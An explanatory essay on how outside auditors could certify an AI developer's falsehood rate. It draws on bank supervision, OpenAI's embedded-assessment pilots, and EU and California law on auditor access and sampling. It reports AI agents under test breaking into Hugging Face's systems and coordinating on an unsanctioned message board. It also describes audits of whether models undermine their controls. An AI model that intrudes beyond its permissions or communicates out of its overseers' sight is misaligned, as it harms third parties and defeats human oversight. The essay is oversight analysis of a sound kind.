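The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has for decades stationed teams of examiners inside the largest ones. Federal law lets the examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and it makes corruptly obstructing an examination a crime.

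Even with these powers, the OCC's examiners at JPMorgan Chase missed growing problems in a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will repay their debts. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on the portfolio in 2012. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank had left the portfolio's figures out of its routine reports to the OCC and answered questions with blanket assurances. The subcommittee also criticised the OCC for accepting incomplete reports. The examiners had offices in the bank but relied on what it chose to send them, so an auditor on a developer's premises needs its own login.

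National banks pay for their supervision through fees set by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A bank that dislikes a finding can't dismiss its examiners or withhold the fee, but it can sometimes change supervisors by changing its type of licence. The mortgage lender Countrywide did this in 2007, moving its bank from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency that Congress later abolished. A developer that could choose between certifiers could likewise leave one whose findings it disliked.

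### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from another non-profit that researches AI safety. They were given two days on site and then invited back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

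METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Three investigators working eight hours a day for six days would have had 144 hours, or about seven seconds per item, which was too little to check all the evidence by reading the originals. The investigators acknowledged that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the output of these analysis agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

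A truthfulness auditor with the same 144 hours could grade about 1,700 answers at five minutes each. If 2% of them were false, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.3% to 2.7%, so the auditor could not tell whether the model met the 1.5% limit. The auditor would do better to spend the visit on the database, the settings and the staff, and to grade the sample elsewhere or in an enclave.

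The certifier's contract should also state who selects the records. A team with six days and more material than it can read is likely to start with the files its hosts suggest. Those files may help the team understand an incident, but nobody can calculate a falsehood rate from them.

### Pledges of employee-like access

Before the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI had given them early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas such as deception and offensive cybersecurity. In these tests the evaluators examined the model but saw little of the company's own systems and records.

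On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all companies building the most advanced AI should give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Engadget, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*) and let them work inside the company. Six days later, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The evaluators will test models and their safeguards, with access that Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes as "comparable to an employee's". They will watch models in training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff.

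Such an evaluator could sample users' conversations only if it gets the same access as an employee who can read them. A company has good reason to let only a few of its staff read customers' chats, so an evaluator with an ordinary engineer's access might see the training code but not the logs. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic planned to announce more evaluators, and Accenture would work for other developers too.

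OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would begin pilots. The contracts give them much less access than an employee would have.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Its researchers can see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of the models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. A truthfulness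 auditor could not let the developer veto the audit period, because the developer could reject any period except the weeks in which its model did best.

METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

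Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* include many transcripts from training and testing, but none from customers. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

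OpenAI's pilots cover training, testing and the company's internal use of its models, so the assessors would not learn from them how often ChatGPT gives users false answers. A certifier could still copy parts of the arrangement, such as the on-site workspace and the right to ask for more records during the audit.

### The argument over access and the October dismissals

Critics complained that OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI employees' Slack messages, and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. Apollo can interview only employees OpenAI has approved. Apollo's researchers must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

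OpenAI replied that it was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, that no standards existed for this kind of assessment, and that it expected the relationships to deepen. According to Boise State Public Radio, it also said that assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the approved list. The critics have the better case on the narrow question of whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

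Restrictions on interviews would matter in a truthfulness audit because a few employees may know things about the log that no document records. Suppose 20 engineers know that a filter removes false answers, and each has a one-in-ten chance of mentioning it to an auditor. If the auditor can interview all of them, there is an 88% chance that at least one will mention it. If the developer allows interviews with only four of them, the chance falls to 34%. If the developer allows interviews only with people who don't know about the filter, the chance is zero.

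Fear can have the same effect as a short list of approved interviewees. If the auditor can speak to all 20 engineers, but worry about their jobs cuts each one's chance of mentioning the filter to one in 50, the auditor has only a 33% chance of hearing about it.

OpenAI's dismissal of several safety researchers became a public dispute in October 2026. OpenAI's reported reason was that they had passed confidential information to METR, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*. Three of them had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thezvi reports. They regard the terms of November's pilots as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access, and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small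 improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous. Koch has a stake in the dispute because his work includes helping AI whistleblowers speak out. OpenAI has a stake too, but it is right that a company needs rules about what information can be shared outside it. Users would be at risk if a developer's staff could give their logs to outsiders on their own initiative. The public accounts do not show what the researchers shared, so we cannot tell from them whether OpenAI was justified in dismissing them.

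A certifier could avoid the problem by agreeing on the rules with the developer before the audit starts. The contract could list the subjects that any employee may discuss with the auditor, such as logging, deletion and how staff build the sample, and protect employees from discipline for discussing them.

Under its contract with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. An auditor with its own login would depend much less on the developer's confirmation. If an engineer mentioned a filter, for example, the auditor could look for it in the code and count the records it had removed.

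### Who pays the auditor

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on 18 September calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions were that AI companies not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator have no other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on its findings.

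Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A fixed fee would meet the letter's condition on payment, but Accenture has difficulty meeting the condition on other business. In December 2025, the two companies announced a commercial partnership to sell Claude to large businesses, including training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Accenture's evaluators published a damaging report on Claude, they would hurt a product that their colleagues sell.

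Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, and the profession tries to manage the conflict of interest with rules and inspections. A truthfulness certifier might have only a few clients, because few companies develop leading language models, and it would then face stronger pressure. If one of five developers provided a fifth of the certifier's income, the certifier would have a financial reason to pass that developer even if its fee didn't depend on the result, because a developer that failed might hire another certifier the next year.

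METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and was discussing a role at Anthropic that it would fund itself. But critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Staff members' previous jobs and friendships can also influence an audit, though it is harder to write rules about them than about fees. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods before someone can move between organisations.

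Transluce and its staff accept no payment for their pilot. OpenAI provides the computing, devices and desks. It also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer has good reason to check people who will handle its secrets, but it could use the same right to reject an auditor known for being strict. The certifier could allow objections only on stated grounds and publish how many people the developer had rejected.

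Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. thezvi cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. thezvi also compares its role to contract work for OpenAI. Independence matters less in a project meant to help OpenAI's researchers find faults in training than in one that certifies the result to the public.

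A certifier could weaken developers' influence over their auditors by choosing the auditors itself. Each developer would pay a fixed amount into a common fund, and the certifier would assign it an auditor and change the assignment every few years. A developer could still withdraw from the scheme, but it couldn't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one and keep its certificate.

### What the auditor may publish

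Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may publicly disclose if these cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also publish what extra access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for its team to explain the conditions and limits of its work, called "meta-transparency".

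These rights are valuable because a company that withholds something has to expect readers to hear about it. But readers still can't judge how much the missing evidence mattered, and have to take the assessor's word. Infobae notes that limits on publishing the supporting evidence could make it hard for others to check how an assessor reached its conclusions.

A falsehood rate would be easier to report under such restrictions. The auditor would publish how many records it drew, how many it could not open and how many it found false, and readers could calculate the lowest and highest possible rates.

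The developer might object to publishing the size of its log, since competitors would like to know how many conversations it handles. The certifier could leave that number out without changing the confidence interval, but then outsiders could not compare it with other evidence of the developer's traffic. As a compromise, the certifier could give its auditors the exact number and publish a rounded one.

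Under the terms of its pilot, Transluce also cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would not affect a truthfulness certificate, which covers a model the public already uses.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and will receive the unredacted report. These appeals bypass the staff who refused a request, but they stay within OpenAI and the foundation that oversees it.

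### Whether the law lets an auditor choose the sample

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving an auditor that right. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. A breach can lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

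The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 lets auditors choose their methods for these audits but requires representative samples that account for changes to the service during the audit period and for how it treats different users. An auditor following these rules could not treat a week of traffic supplied by the platform as if it covered the whole year. The law doesn't require a random draw, though, and "representative" is loose enough to allow weak methods.

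The Act lets the platform choose its auditor, but it also has independence rules that a certifier could borrow. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

These audits check whether a platform meets its legal duties, such as assessing the risks its service creates for society. They do not measure how often its answers are false. A chatbot would be subject to them only if the Commission designated it as a very large platform or search engine.

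Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can do this when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating serious risks. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

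Under Article 92, the Commission's experts could choose their own test questions, but the article does not mention records of users' conversations. The Commission can also ask the developer for information it needs to check compliance, and might try to obtain those records that way. A private certifier has no rights under either power.

Early versions of two 2025 California bills dealt with private AI auditing. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. This is close to the arrangement between certifier and developer considered here, with a legal incentive to take part. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not have given auditors access to a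 developer's database.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company that signed, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI claims that its pilots support its commitments under the accord. If they do, the accord allows an assessment in which the company approves the assessor's staff and decides which extra records they see.

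| Law, bill or accord | Access | Who chooses what to examine | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act and Regulation 2024/436 | All relevant data and premises | Auditor, whose samples must be representative | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The model, including source code; user logs not mentioned | European Commission or its experts | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
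| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Terms of the private certifying organisation | Certifying organisation, under a plan the attorney general approves | No certificate, and so no help in lawsuits |
| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | No new right | Not covered | None for the developer |
| White House accord (2026) | Assessment of safety controls | In OpenAI's pilots, assessor and company by agreement, with OpenAI deciding on extra access | None in law |

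Most of these measures concern safety. A company could satisfy them with a thorough examination of whether its models resist being switched off or help people make weapons, without anyone checking the models' answers about tax or medicine.

A certifier therefore has to obtain the right to choose the sample through its contract with the developer. The contract could copy the Digital Services Act's wording on data and premises and add a term the Act lacks, requiring that the auditor draw the records at random, under its own login, from the list it has checked. The only penalty for refusing would be the loss of the certificate, which will matter little to a developer unless its customers or insurers ask for one.
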